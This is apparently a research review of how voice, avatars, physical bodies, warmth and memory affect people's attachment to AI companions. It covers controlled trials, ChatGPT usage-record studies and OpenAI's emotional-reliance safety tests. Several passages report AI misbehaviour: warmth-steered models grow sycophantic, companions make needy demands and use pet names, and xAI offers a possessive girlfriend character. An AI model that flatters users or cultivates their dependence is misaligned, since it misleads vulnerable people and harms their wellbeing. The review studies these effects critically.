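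The user supplies the toy's history, and the app builds a personality and a set of memories from it. The app adds to these from conversations and from adventures it invents, which the character recounts in an illustrated diary. The character knows only what the toy plausibly would, so a seal given a maths problem tilts its head instead of solving it. When the user points the phone's camera at the toy, speech bubbles appear beside it, and the app can detect a hand stroking it. In Andriella and colleagues' terms, choosing the toy is customisation and the growing store of memories is personalisation.

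Jiang's team first interviewed nine people about their objects. All nine wanted a recognisable character more than a photorealistic one, and seven rejected the idea of a fluent speaking voice as "eerie". A beautiful voice might be out of character for a toy that has been silent for years. Deco therefore uses text by default, unless the toy represents a film or game character whose voice the software can copy.

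The researchers then asked 25 people with treasured objects to use Deco and a digital-only companion in a single session and rate both on 7-point scales. The digital-only companion used the same language model and had its own pixel-art avatar, name, personality and backstory, but no link to a physical object. Deco scored 5.80 for emotional bond against 3.36 for the other companion, and 6.01 against 3.87 for companionship. Twenty-four of the 25 participants preferred Deco.

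These differences are very large for a short session, probably because Deco started with an advantage. Someone who has travelled with a toy seal for four years already loves the seal, and a questionnaire can't easily separate that from affection for the app. Jiang and colleagues also prepared two days of diary entries for Deco but don't describe doing so for the other companion. Still, the toy's history alone doesn't explain the result, because the twelve participants who gave the digital-only companion a backstory based on real memories of their object also felt a stronger bond with Deco.

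The link with a real object also had drawbacks. One woman's companion was based on a bag, and it described its day mostly in terms of protecting her earphones. Another participant had little to say about the history of a favourite blanket and was the only one to prefer the digital-only companion. Six people said the digital-only companion seemed more to have a life of its own.

Seventeen participants then used Deco at home for a week. Their average well-being rose from 2.65 to 3.01 on a six-point scale, while their loneliness did not change reliably. The study had no comparison group, and the volunteers may have been the people who liked Deco best, so neither result shows what effect the app had. Their accounts are more informative. Twelve said that the app had changed how they saw or treated the physical object, and some felt that it had become more alive. When another user mentioned feeling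 dizzy, her companion became gloomy and she found herself managing its mood. She began to keep bad news from it, even though it was meant to comfort her.

### Why the effect of a body is hard to isolate

Participants in the laboratory sent almost the same number of messages to Deco (205) and the digital-only companion (210), but the content differed. Questions about what the companion was doing or feeling made up 24.9% of messages to Deco and 12.4% of those to the digital-only companion. Participants told the digital-only companion more about their own lives (24.8% of messages, against 13.7% for Deco). Since a language model replies to what people write, the two companions must also have given different kinds of answers. Differences in their ratings could therefore reflect the conversations as well as the companions' physical or digital form.

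*The Body That Speaks* uses a thought experiment to argue that the same chatbot can produce very different interactions depending on the body that speaks its words. Most people would react differently to a plan for ending a recession if they heard it from a small child than if they heard it from a scholarly-looking adult. They would ask different follow-up questions, and the two conversations would soon have little in common.

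Suppose that adding an avatar to a voice assistant raises users' average closeness rating from 3.0 to 3.6, a total effect of 0.6. Some of that increase may come directly from seeing a face. Some may also come from the conversation, because users open up to the face, the assistant replies more warmly, and those replies make them feel closer. A company deciding whether to add an avatar needs to know the total effect, while a psychologist studying how faces affect people would also want to measure the direct effect separately.

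Comparing only people whose conversations were equally personal would not isolate the avatar's direct effect on closeness, because it would undo the benefit of random assignment. The people who talked openly without an avatar would mostly be those who open up to anything, while those who talked openly with one would also include shy people whom the avatar had encouraged. Any difference in closeness could then come from the participants' personalities.

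A better solution is to fix the conversation in advance, although more control makes the experience less like using a real product. In the Auckland trial, Holly followed the same script with everyone, but participants could answer freely. The videos of Otto fixed both sides of the conversation, so viewers didn't talk to Otto themselves.

The total effect in ordinary conversation could be measured with Deskmate, Hamada and Gu's program that animates a character from the sound of an existing voice assistant. A version for online experiments can randomly assign participants to see no avatar, a motionless avatar, or the same avatar with a moving mouth, while all of them use the same commercial service. Comparing the motionless avatar with no avatar would give the effect of having a figure on the screen, and comparing the moving avatar with the motionless one would give the effect of its movement.

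The program hides the avatar while participants fill in questionnaires, so everyone sees the same screen. Participants use their own accounts, so random assignment also has to balance out differences in their chosen voices, paid plans and past conversations with the assistant. To measure the direct effect, Hamada and Gu propose playing the same recorded speech to everyone.

Deskmate doesn't record what people say, so researchers who want to know how an avatar changes the conversation would have to ask participants for their chat logs. Any result would also apply only to the version of the assistant that people used, since the provider can change its voice or manner at any time. Hamada and Gu had not run a study with users when they described Deskmate in November 2026, and they plan to register the details of an experiment separately.

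## Month-long randomised trials

Unlike the short experiments, trials that last about a month can test whether people become more attached to an expressive system than to a plainer one, and whether they end up more or less lonely.

### Four weeks of typing or talking to ChatGPT

In the ChatGPT trial described earlier, Fang and colleagues tested text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice, each with three kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

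Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the trial. Randomly assigned groups can stop being comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. If people who dislike talking aloud quit the voice groups but stayed in the text groups, the final comparison would make voice look better than it is.

The engaging voice also came with its own wording. If a user mentions a bad night's sleep, a neutral assistant might advise her to avoid coffee after lunch, while an engaging one might groan in sympathy and ask what kept her awake. The second reply has warmer words as well as a warmer tone, and it ends with a question that keeps her talking.

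People spent more time with the chatbot when it spoke. The text groups averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral-voice groups 5.56, and the engaging-voice groups 6.16, about 42% more than the text groups. The mode itself probably caused the difference, because the researchers assigned it at random. But the extra time alone doesn't show attachment, since listening to a reply usually takes longer than reading it.

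### Why the results changed between versions

The trial has two published versions, which report different results for voice. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used voice ended the month less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, after adjusting for daily minutes of use. The advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revision from later that year, found no significant effect of any mode or conversation type, even though the chatbot and its users had behaved differently across the groups.

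The adjustment for minutes of use probably explains much of the disagreement. Heavy users finished the month more dependent, and the voice groups had heavier use partly because of the voice. Holding minutes fixed therefore removes part of the voice's effect on dependence.

It also breaks the randomised comparison, just as matching avatar users by how openly they talked would. In the invented figures below, the voice has no effect on dependence. Half the people in each group need little company and half need a lot. That need alone determines their dependence scores, and the voice keeps everyone talking for three minutes longer.

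| Group | Low-need users | High-need users | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3 minutes, score 1.2 | 6 minutes, score 1.8 | 4.5 minutes, score 1.5 |
| Voice | 6 minutes, score 1.2 | 9 minutes, score 1.8 | 7.5 minutes, score 1.5 |

The group averages correctly show no difference in dependence. If researchers compare only people who talked for six minutes, they match the least needy voice users with the neediest text users. The voice users then score 1.2 and the text users 1.8, which wrongly suggests that voice protects against dependence.

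The March figures allow a rough correction. With minutes held equal, the engaging-voice group scored 0.114 points below the text group for dependence. Each additional standard deviation of daily use (a measure of how widely people's minutes were spread) went with a score 0.106 points higher. One standard deviation was about 2.7 minutes, judging from the averages and spread in the three groups and assuming that the groups were equal in size. The extra 1.81 minutes are then about 0.67 of a standard deviation, and the calculation runs:

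0.67 × 0.106 ≈ 0.07

0.114 − 0.07 ≈ 0.04

Without the adjustment, the advantage of the engaging voice falls from 0.114 points to about 0.04 on a 1-to-5 scale. A reader who took 0.106 as the increase per minute would get 0.19 instead of 0.07 and wrongly conclude that the voice had made people more dependent.

The results may also have changed because the March analysis counted each person five times. Its regression table lists 4,896 degrees of freedom, a number that should be slightly below the number of independent observations, which was 981 if each person had one final score. Five rows per person would give 4,905, and subtracting nine estimated quantities gives exactly 4,896. This error would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five), so chance differences would have looked reliable. This is an inference from one number in a table, but it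 would help explain why significant effects later vanished.

The revised result is much more reliable, though it doesn't prove that voice has no effect. With roughly 327 people in each mode, a comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, and adjusting for starting scores makes it possible to detect smaller ones. A large effect of voice on loneliness or dependence over four weeks therefore looks unlikely, at least for people who talk for five or six minutes a day, but the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

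The trial may also have missed an early effect on dependence. The first dependence score came after a week of use, so it isn't a true baseline. If the engaging voice made people more dependent within days and they stayed that way, an analysis that adjusts for the week-one score would not detect the increase.

### People who chose to talk more

In both versions, people who used the chatbot more finished with worse scores, whichever mode they had. This finding made the headlines. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Fang was wary of people concluding that more use would necessarily do harm. Participants chose how long to talk, so the link between heavier use and worse scores is only a correlation.

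Critics of the March version argue that people who were already lonely or distressed probably sought out the chatbot more, and that the analysis couldn't distinguish this from harm because it predicted people's final scores instead of the change in their scores. In their example, a participant starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, uses the chatbot heavily and improves to 22. He is still lonelier than most people, so they say the analysis would pair his heavy use with a high loneliness score and leave out his improvement.

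That objection doesn't work, because the analysis adjusted for starting scores. It gave starting loneliness a weight of 0.877, so it would predict a final score of about 30 for someone who began at 32. If that person finished at 22, far better than predicted, his heavy use would count in the chatbot's favour. Analysing the change in score instead of the final score would also leave the estimate for minutes the same, provided the starting score stayed in the regression.

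The broader concern remains, because two people with the same loneliness score on the first day may go on to have very different months, and a single questionnaire measures loneliness imprecisely. Critics propose assigning some people to longer daily use, which would settle the matter far better than any reanalysis of the existing data.

The critics also note that use was light, averaging 5.32 minutes a day, and that the effects were tiny. They reasonably doubt that so little conversation could make anyone lonelier but acknowledge that a trial of such light use also can't rule out harm to people who talk to a companion for hours. They are less convincing when they suggest that the main lesson should be the average fall in loneliness, especially with the engaging voice, because the trial had no group without a chatbot and the difference between voices disappeared in the revision.

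According to OpenAI, people with a stronger tendency towards attachment in their relationships, and those who saw the AI as a friend who could fit into their personal lives, were more likely to have negative outcomes. In the revised paper, greater trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it were associated with more dependence and problematic use. These too are correlations. Trust might lead to dependence, or people who depend on a chatbot might find it comfortable to trust it.

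### Turning warmth up and down

A larger trial varied the warmth of a chatbot's words, without giving it a voice or body. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to chat with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team, mostly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, altered the model's internal calculations because they wanted finer control than written instructions allow.

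A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Kirk's team gathered thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one that tried to build a relationship and one that avoided doing so. They then searched for a single list of numbers, the steering vector, that made the warmer reply more likely when added to the activations and the colder one more likely when subtracted. During a conversation the model used:

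new activations = original activations + *λ* × steering vector

The multiplier *λ* sets the dose of warmth or coldness. In a toy example with activations of (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and a steering vector of (0.1, 0.3, −0.2), a *λ* of 0.5 gives (0.25, −0.35, 0.8), a half dose of warmth. A *λ* of −1 gives (0.1, −0.8, 1.1), a full dose of coldness. The real lists contain thousands of numbers, and the researchers changed the activations at one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1.

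At the warm end, the model joked, showed a personality, simulated emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed interest in the user. At the cold end, it was formal and distant. Participants couldn't easily undo their setting. When the researchers simulated users who asked the model to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool, the steered model's warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the warmth of models that relied on written instructions changed by about four points.

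The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of *λ* from −1 to 1. They also assigned people to talk about either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to use a model that either remembered earlier conversations or started afresh each day. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the month. Another 1,506 people, recruited from the same pool, had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

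Steering the model to be warmer had the unwanted effect of making it more sycophantic. Its scores on tests of flattering agreement rose from 36.9% at a *λ* of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range of *λ* than in the trial. People who bonded with the warm model may have been responding partly to being told repeatedly that they were right.

### Appeal and attachment over four weeks

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold ones, which were plain and formal. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Declining ratings of the warm models accounted for only about half of this change. They fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19.

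Participants found the warm and cold models equally helpful throughout. A developer who tunes a model on people's reactions to single conversations, as is common in preference training, would therefore overestimate how much those people will value warmth after a month of use.

The results for attachment were different. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking participants each Friday how far they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were finished for the week. Users of the warm models scored 6.04 points higher on this measure. They also scored 10.34 points higher on feeling understood by the AI, and were slightly more willing to confide in it and rely on it.

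Sadness rose in every group, by 1.92 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warmer models. If the growth was steady, the reported rates imply a gap between warm and cold models of roughly 4.7 points after the first week and 7.4 after the fourth. Most of the gap was therefore present by the end of the first week, and the widening is only just statistically significant. The overall rise came mainly in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access. Some may have been sorry that an enjoyable, paid study was ending, but that would apply equally to people with cold models, so it can't explain the gap.

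Participants' sense of being understood declined over the month, and declined faster with the warm models. Together with the fading appeal, this matches what the distinction between liking and wanting predicts: people enjoyed the warm AI less over time but minded leaving it more. Excitement normally wanes in human relationships too, as Kirk's team point out, but the feeling of mutual understanding usually grows.

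A single questionnaire item about sadness is a weak measure of attachment, so the researchers added a behavioural test. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for staying to say goodbye, but 44% did. Politeness could explain some of this, but the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation, and participants who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than those who did not (65.6 against 35.9).

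This test gives less support for an effect of warmth. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one, so warm and cold models did not differ reliably on average. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23.0% of participants became sadder at parting over time while liking the model less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern, a rise of about 4.3 percentage points. When they compared people who discussed their emotions with a warm model to people who discussed politics with a cold one, they estimated one more for every 11. They call the pattern a signal of dependency formation, which seems too strong. They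 classified people by whether each measure rose or fell, however slightly, so someone who became a little sadder at parting and liked the model a little less would qualify.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a *λ* of about 0.5 and were lower with the warmest model. Kirk's team compare this to the uncanny valley, suggesting that people recoil from gushing language or claims of a childhood from a machine. Because there were only five settings, the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5. The result fits the short experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, in which nearly all the benefit of warmth came between the minimal and medium settings.

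It also suggests that commercial models are not far from the setting that produced the most attachment. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were steadily warmer. The median model from 2025 matched a *λ* of 0.28, more than halfway from Llama's default manner to that setting.

The clear effects of warmth in Kirk's trial don't conflict with the ChatGPT trial, which found no clear effects of voice. Kirk's team compared friendly models with deliberately cold ones, a wider contrast than most people meet in real products, and had about 800 people on each side. Participants in the ChatGPT trial all used an assistant that was at least civil. The trials also measured different outcomes, and people feel a little sad that a week's conversations are over much more readily than they feel that they need a chatbot.

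### Memory compared with warmth

Kirk's team assigned memory and warmth separately, so they could compare a system that adapts to its user with one that only seems like a person. In the memory condition, another language model summarised each conversation, noting facts about the user, their preferences and feelings, and any advice the AI had given. The chatbot received these summaries before the next session, with instructions to use them. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants gave average ratings of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without.

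The table gives the average effects in points out of 100, except for the two health measures.

| Outcome | Warm model compared with cold | Memory compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +5.44 | No reliable difference |
| Engaging | +7.40 | No reliable difference |
| Helpful | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | +2.98 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | +4.53 |
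| Emotional health | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Social health | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Warmth did much more than memory to make the AI feel like a friend. Kirk and colleagues say that memory improved some measures of the relationship itself but mostly made no difference. This fits poorly with the attachment account, which predicts that memory matters a lot.

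Among people whose AI remembered nothing from previous days, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one. The warm manner had given people the sense that the AI knew them, and Kirk's team think this may be why real memory added so little.

A month may be too short to test the effect of memory fairly. After 20 brief conversations, an AI has fairly little to remember, and a summary is a crude record of someone's life. A companion that a person has confided in for two years has far more to draw on and would be much harder to replace.

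The topic of conversation affected reliance more than warmth did. People who discussed their emotions scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, while warmth added 2.71 points, and the gap between topics grew over the month. Part of that gap comes from the questions used to measure reliance, which asked whether people had wanted to talk to the AI about problems between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice, because people who debated policy had received little advice to act on. In the March version of the ChatGPT trial, by contrast, OpenAI reported that impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users, but the revised analysis found no significant effect of conversation type.

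### Loneliness and well-being

People felt better immediately after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, by 2.53 points out of 100, but this difference faded over the month. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Warmth had no detectable effect on health after four weeks. The estimated change in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. This null result is much more informative than the ChatGPT trial's because it rules out all but very small average benefits or harms over a month.

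Participants who talked about their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group was better off and the emotional group was no worse off, so the gap may reflect a benefit from discussing policy daily rather than harm from discussing feelings. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

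In both trials, every group talked to an AI. In a three-week trial of Replika, some of the 183 participants played word games instead. Guingrich and Graziano, who ran that trial, found that the chatbot made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships. With groups of about 80, the trial would often have missed an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so it can rule out large harm or benefit but little else.

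Other trials have found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, and the timing of the measurements may explain the difference. In a week-long study that De Freitas describes, talking to an AI companion made people less lonely each day, but the benefit did not build up from one session to the next. Someone who answers a questionnaire just after a pleasant chat could easily report relief that would not show up in a monthly average. De Freitas also questions the trial in which texting a human stranger reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, because it is unclear whether that chatbot remembered anything from one day to the next. Memory had little effect in Kirk's trial, so a lack of memory seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

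Averages may also hide strong reactions in some people. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, participants who saw the chatbot Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. De Freitas takes this pattern as a sign that an AI changes people's social lives only if they see it as humanlike. But the researchers did not assign participants to see Replika as humanlike. Those who did had often wanted company more to begin with, and people hoping for a change in their social lives may be quicker both to see a chatbot as humanlike and to notice a change.

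## Usage records and safety tests of deployed voice assistants

Researchers can pay people to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day, but the people most likely to become attached may talk to one for hours. Companies already have records of such users. OpenAI reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, though some of them only dictate messages.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of these records and accompanied the month-long ChatGPT trial. Starting in late 2024, the researchers analysed more than 3 million conversations, followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for three months and collected 4,076 survey replies. They expected real-time speech to encourage more emotional use than text.

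### Finding emotional cues without reading the chats

To protect users' privacy, only a language model read the conversations, answering 25 set questions about them. Each question, which Phang and colleagues call a classifier, checks for one sign that emotion played a part in the exchange.

The "pet name" classifier uses a language model to check whether the assistant has called the user something like "honey", "sweetie" or "baby". The model receives this question, part of the conversation with one message marked, and general rules, such as ignoring any fiction the user wanted help with. It must answer yes, no or unsure. In the researchers' sample conversation, a user tells ChatGPT that it is their best friend, and ChatGPT replies, "Neat!" The correct answer is no, because the question concerns only the assistant's words and "Neat!" is not a pet name. A separate classifier checks for affection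 from the user.

Five of the classifiers look for broad themes across a whole conversation: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 look for specific cues, and the software runs them only if a related broad classifier has already answered yes. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations contain little emotion. The study needed about 36 million classifications, or roughly 12 per conversation instead of 25. (OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which seems to count classifications and so makes the study sound more than ten times as large.)

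Long conversations can cause trouble for this method. In most of the analyses, one flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. Suppose a classifier wrongly answers yes for 1% of messages. It would then wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones, so talkative people would look more emotional than they were. Phang and colleagues tested a correction, which asks how likely a random sample of *K* messages would be to include a flagged one:

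score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here *N* is the number of messages, *m* is the number flagged, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If one of a conversation's 40 messages is flagged and *K* is 10, the conversation scores 0.25 instead of 1. When the researchers scored conversations from the trial this way, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern stayed much the same.

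The researchers validated each classifier on only a small set of examples and warn against relying on any individual result, but they found that the classifiers' results matched what users said about themselves. Among about 400 users who answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection towards it, sought more support from it and more often attributed human qualities to it.

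### Why voice conversations contained more emotion

Before the main study, Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on a separate set of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. A cue can be much more common in voice and still be rare. If it appeared in 2 of every 1,000 text conversations and 10 of every 1,000 voice conversations, it would be five times as common in voice but absent from 99% of voice conversations.

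People also choose when to speak and when to type. Someone might type questions about a spreadsheet at work, then talk about her day on the drive home. Her voice conversations would contain far more emotion even if the voice had no effect on her.

The gap did not appear in the randomised trial, where researchers assigned participants to voice or text. In the trial, ChatGPT's messages contained more emotional cues when participants typed than when they used either voice. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversation tend to choose voice. That is probably the main explanation for the gap, although the trial may have missed some of the effect of voice on people who like it, because nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode and many had to discuss assigned topics.

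The preliminary analysis also compared ChatGPT's older cascaded system, Standard Voice Mode, with the more expressive Advanced Voice Mode. Advanced Voice Mode produced slightly fewer emotional cues on average, although it should have produced more if expressiveness drew out emotion.

This is weak evidence against a simple link between an expressive voice and emotional conversation. Phang and colleagues point out that Advanced Voice Mode was new, so people may not have got used to it. People who already confided in Standard Voice Mode may also have kept using it.

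The replies may have differed in wording as well as sound. Standard Voice Mode read a text model's replies aloud, and in the trial, text replies contained the most emotional cues. Standard Voice Mode's small lead could therefore come from warmer wording.

The classifiers also use transcripts, which leave out tone. If a user mentions a bad day, a text model might write, "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful", while an expressive voice could convey as much sympathy by saying "Oh no" softly. A classifier would be more likely to detect the sympathy in the first reply. The method therefore probably undercounts emotion in the most expressive voice mode, so it can't establish that expressiveness has no effect.

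### A small group of very emotional users

For the main study, the researchers identified the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode on each day. Anyone who made this list once stayed in the study as a "power user". The comparison group was a random sample of other users of the same voice mode, so this part of the research does not cover people who only type.

Even among the power users, emotional conversation was unusual. For most cues, most of the roughly 6,000 people who conversed mainly in English triggered the classifier less than 1% of the time or never. Cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. This group would be almost invisible in an average across all users.

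Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did. Some of the widest gaps, more than twofold, were for ChatGPT using pet names, expressing a desire (such as wanting the user to keep talking) and making needy demands. Some users may have asked ChatGPT to act like a partner, or it may have drifted into that role over many emotional exchanges. The researchers kept only the classifiers' answers, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

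It is less likely that most of these users had set up such a partner in advance, because power users who had given ChatGPT custom instructions about how to respond triggered the classifiers about as often as those who had not. Such instructions are customisation in the sense used earlier. Users could still have asked for a partner during the conversation.

Phang and colleagues also looked for change over time. For each power user with at least 14 days of activity, they calculated the daily share of conversations containing a given cue and fitted a straight line to those shares. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but for a small number of users, emotional cues appeared in a steadily growing share of conversations.

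This is weak evidence that talking to an expressive voice seldom draws people in further, because people joined the study only after a day of exceptionally heavy use. If that day came at an emotional peak, such as the week after a break-up, their later conversations would probably have become calmer anyway. Anyone who had grown attached before joining might also show no further increase. The upward slopes are equally hard to interpret, since a bereavement could make someone's conversations more emotional regardless of what ChatGPT did.

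The survey received 4,076 replies, 1,743 from power users and 2,333 from the comparison group. The two groups' answers differed less than their usage might suggest. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of each group agreed with either statement. Power users also expected to be slightly more upset if its voice or personality changed significantly.

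That last result is relevant to separation distress, a sign of attachment, although people may be poor at predicting how a change would affect them. The survey may also have missed some of the most devoted voice users because it appeared as an optional pop-up on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

### Estimating how many people are attached

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, as do 0.03% of messages. These figures cover both spoken and typed conversations. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

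If the same rate applied to the 150 million people who use voice or dictation each week, it would amount to about 225,000 people. The true number could be higher, since people seeking emotional conversation seem to prefer voice, or lower, since many of the 150 million only dictate.

Rare conditions are also difficult to count accurately. If 1,500 of every million users are attached, a detector that catches 90% of them will flag 1,350. If it also wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else, it will add about 1,000 more. The estimate would then be 0.23% instead of 0.15%, and more than four in ten of the people flagged would have been flagged wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

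### From a warning to a test score

OpenAI had warned about emotional reliance on voice before it had much data. Its 2024 system card for GPT-4o suggested that a humanlike voice could make people more likely to treat the model as human and to trust it when it was wrong. The company thought that users might need less human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It also wondered whether a model that lets people interrupt at any time might change their manners with one another. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment until it began the research with MIT that autumn.

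Safety tests at the time were poorly suited to finding problems with tone. OpenAI converted written test questions into synthetic speech and played them to GPT-4o. With a few exceptions, it then scored only the words of the reply, so a harmless sentence spoken in a seductive voice would have passed. OpenAI also recognised that the synthetic questions might not capture the range of intonation and feeling in real users' voices.

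In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card*, the score is the share of replies that do not break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment, as judged by other AI models. For example, if a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, the model should be friendly but encourage them to value human company too.

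The size of an improvement depends heavily on how OpenAI measures it. In automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 followed the rules 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version, which is a 94% fall in bad replies. In ordinary use, OpenAI estimated a fall of about 80%. When clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, they found only 42% fewer undesirable answers. The different baselines explain some of this variation, and differences in judgement may also contribute. Across several mental health topics, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable.

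### Testing GPT-Live

OpenAI built two new sets of voice tests for GPT-Live. The first uses recordings from people who had agreed to share their conversations. The company removes personal details, transcribes the audio, generates the new model's response and evaluates it. For the second, OpenAI writes prompts based on its safety rules, concentrating on difficult cases, and converts the prompts to speech.

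The table shows some of the scores OpenAI reported, where higher is better. Free accounts use the mini model by default.

| Test | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, real audio | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Emotional reliance, synthetic audio | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Self-harm, real audio | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
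| Self-harm, synthetic audio | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

In tests on real audio, GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor in only one of six categories, emotional reliance. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a drop that OpenAI says was not statistically significant. Both new models also scored lowest in this category.

The company doesn't give the number of recordings. If each score is the share of acceptable replies, there were probably fewer than about 270, because a difference of 0.06 would usually be statistically significant with that many. With 100 recordings, for example, the number of bad replies would have risen from 12 to 18, and the plausible range for the true change in the score would run from a fall of about 0.16 to a rise of about 0.04. Such a test can't show that GPT-Live made emotional reliance worse, but it is also weak evidence that it didn't.

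The choice of recordings makes GPT-Live-1's lower score slightly more worrying. OpenAI built the test around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not yet handled well. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so even an equally good model would likely do a little better on them. GPT-Live-1 did at least as well as Advanced Voice Mode in the other five categories.

This result still matters despite GPT-Live's large gains on synthetic audio. The synthetic prompts follow OpenAI's written rules closely, so the problem is usually clear. Real conversations are more ambiguous, have longer histories and may include repeated attempts to push the model into a bad reply. OpenAI says that failures on real audio can also be subtler and less severe. Emotional reliance may be especially hard to test with a single invented prompt because it tends to build gradually. For example, saying goodnight to an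 assistant once is not alarming, but it might matter if a user has done it every night for a year and no longer phones her sister.

OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases for the test, so a score of 0.82 does not mean that 18% of conversations go wrong. To estimate how often GPT-Live gives a bad reply in ordinary use, researchers would also need to know how often the situations it tests arise. As a rough illustration, if they arise in 0.03% of messages, the company's 2025 figure for all of ChatGPT, and the model handles 18% of them badly, about one message in 18,500 would get a bad reply. The real rate could be lower, since most cases are easier than those in the test, or higher if voice attracts more people seeking an emotional connection.

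Even an accurate rate of bad replies would not measure harm, because some users will be unharmed by a clingy reply, while others may become dependent on an assistant that never breaks a rule. A pleasant voice that is always available might encourage attachment through thousands of acceptable replies, and a test that grades them one at a time would not detect this. Researchers would have to follow users over months and ask how they were doing. OpenAI said when it launched GPT-Live that it was introducing longer-term measurement and monitoring of emotional reliance, which could help provide this evidence if it publishes the results.

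OpenAI also had testers inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour from GPT-Live, without the additional safeguards that protect ordinary users. Early on, they found problems including emotional reliance, which the company made a priority. OpenAI says later rounds of testing confirmed that its fixes were robust, but gives no figures for how often testers still succeeded.

### What xAI has published about its companions

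xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, goes further than OpenAI in giving its AI a body and personality. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* describes animated 3D characters that react with movements and facial expressions. One of them, Ani, is a possessive anime girlfriend. xAI designed the characters to change as a subscriber builds a "relationship" with them, so they combine humanlike presentation with something closer to personalisation.

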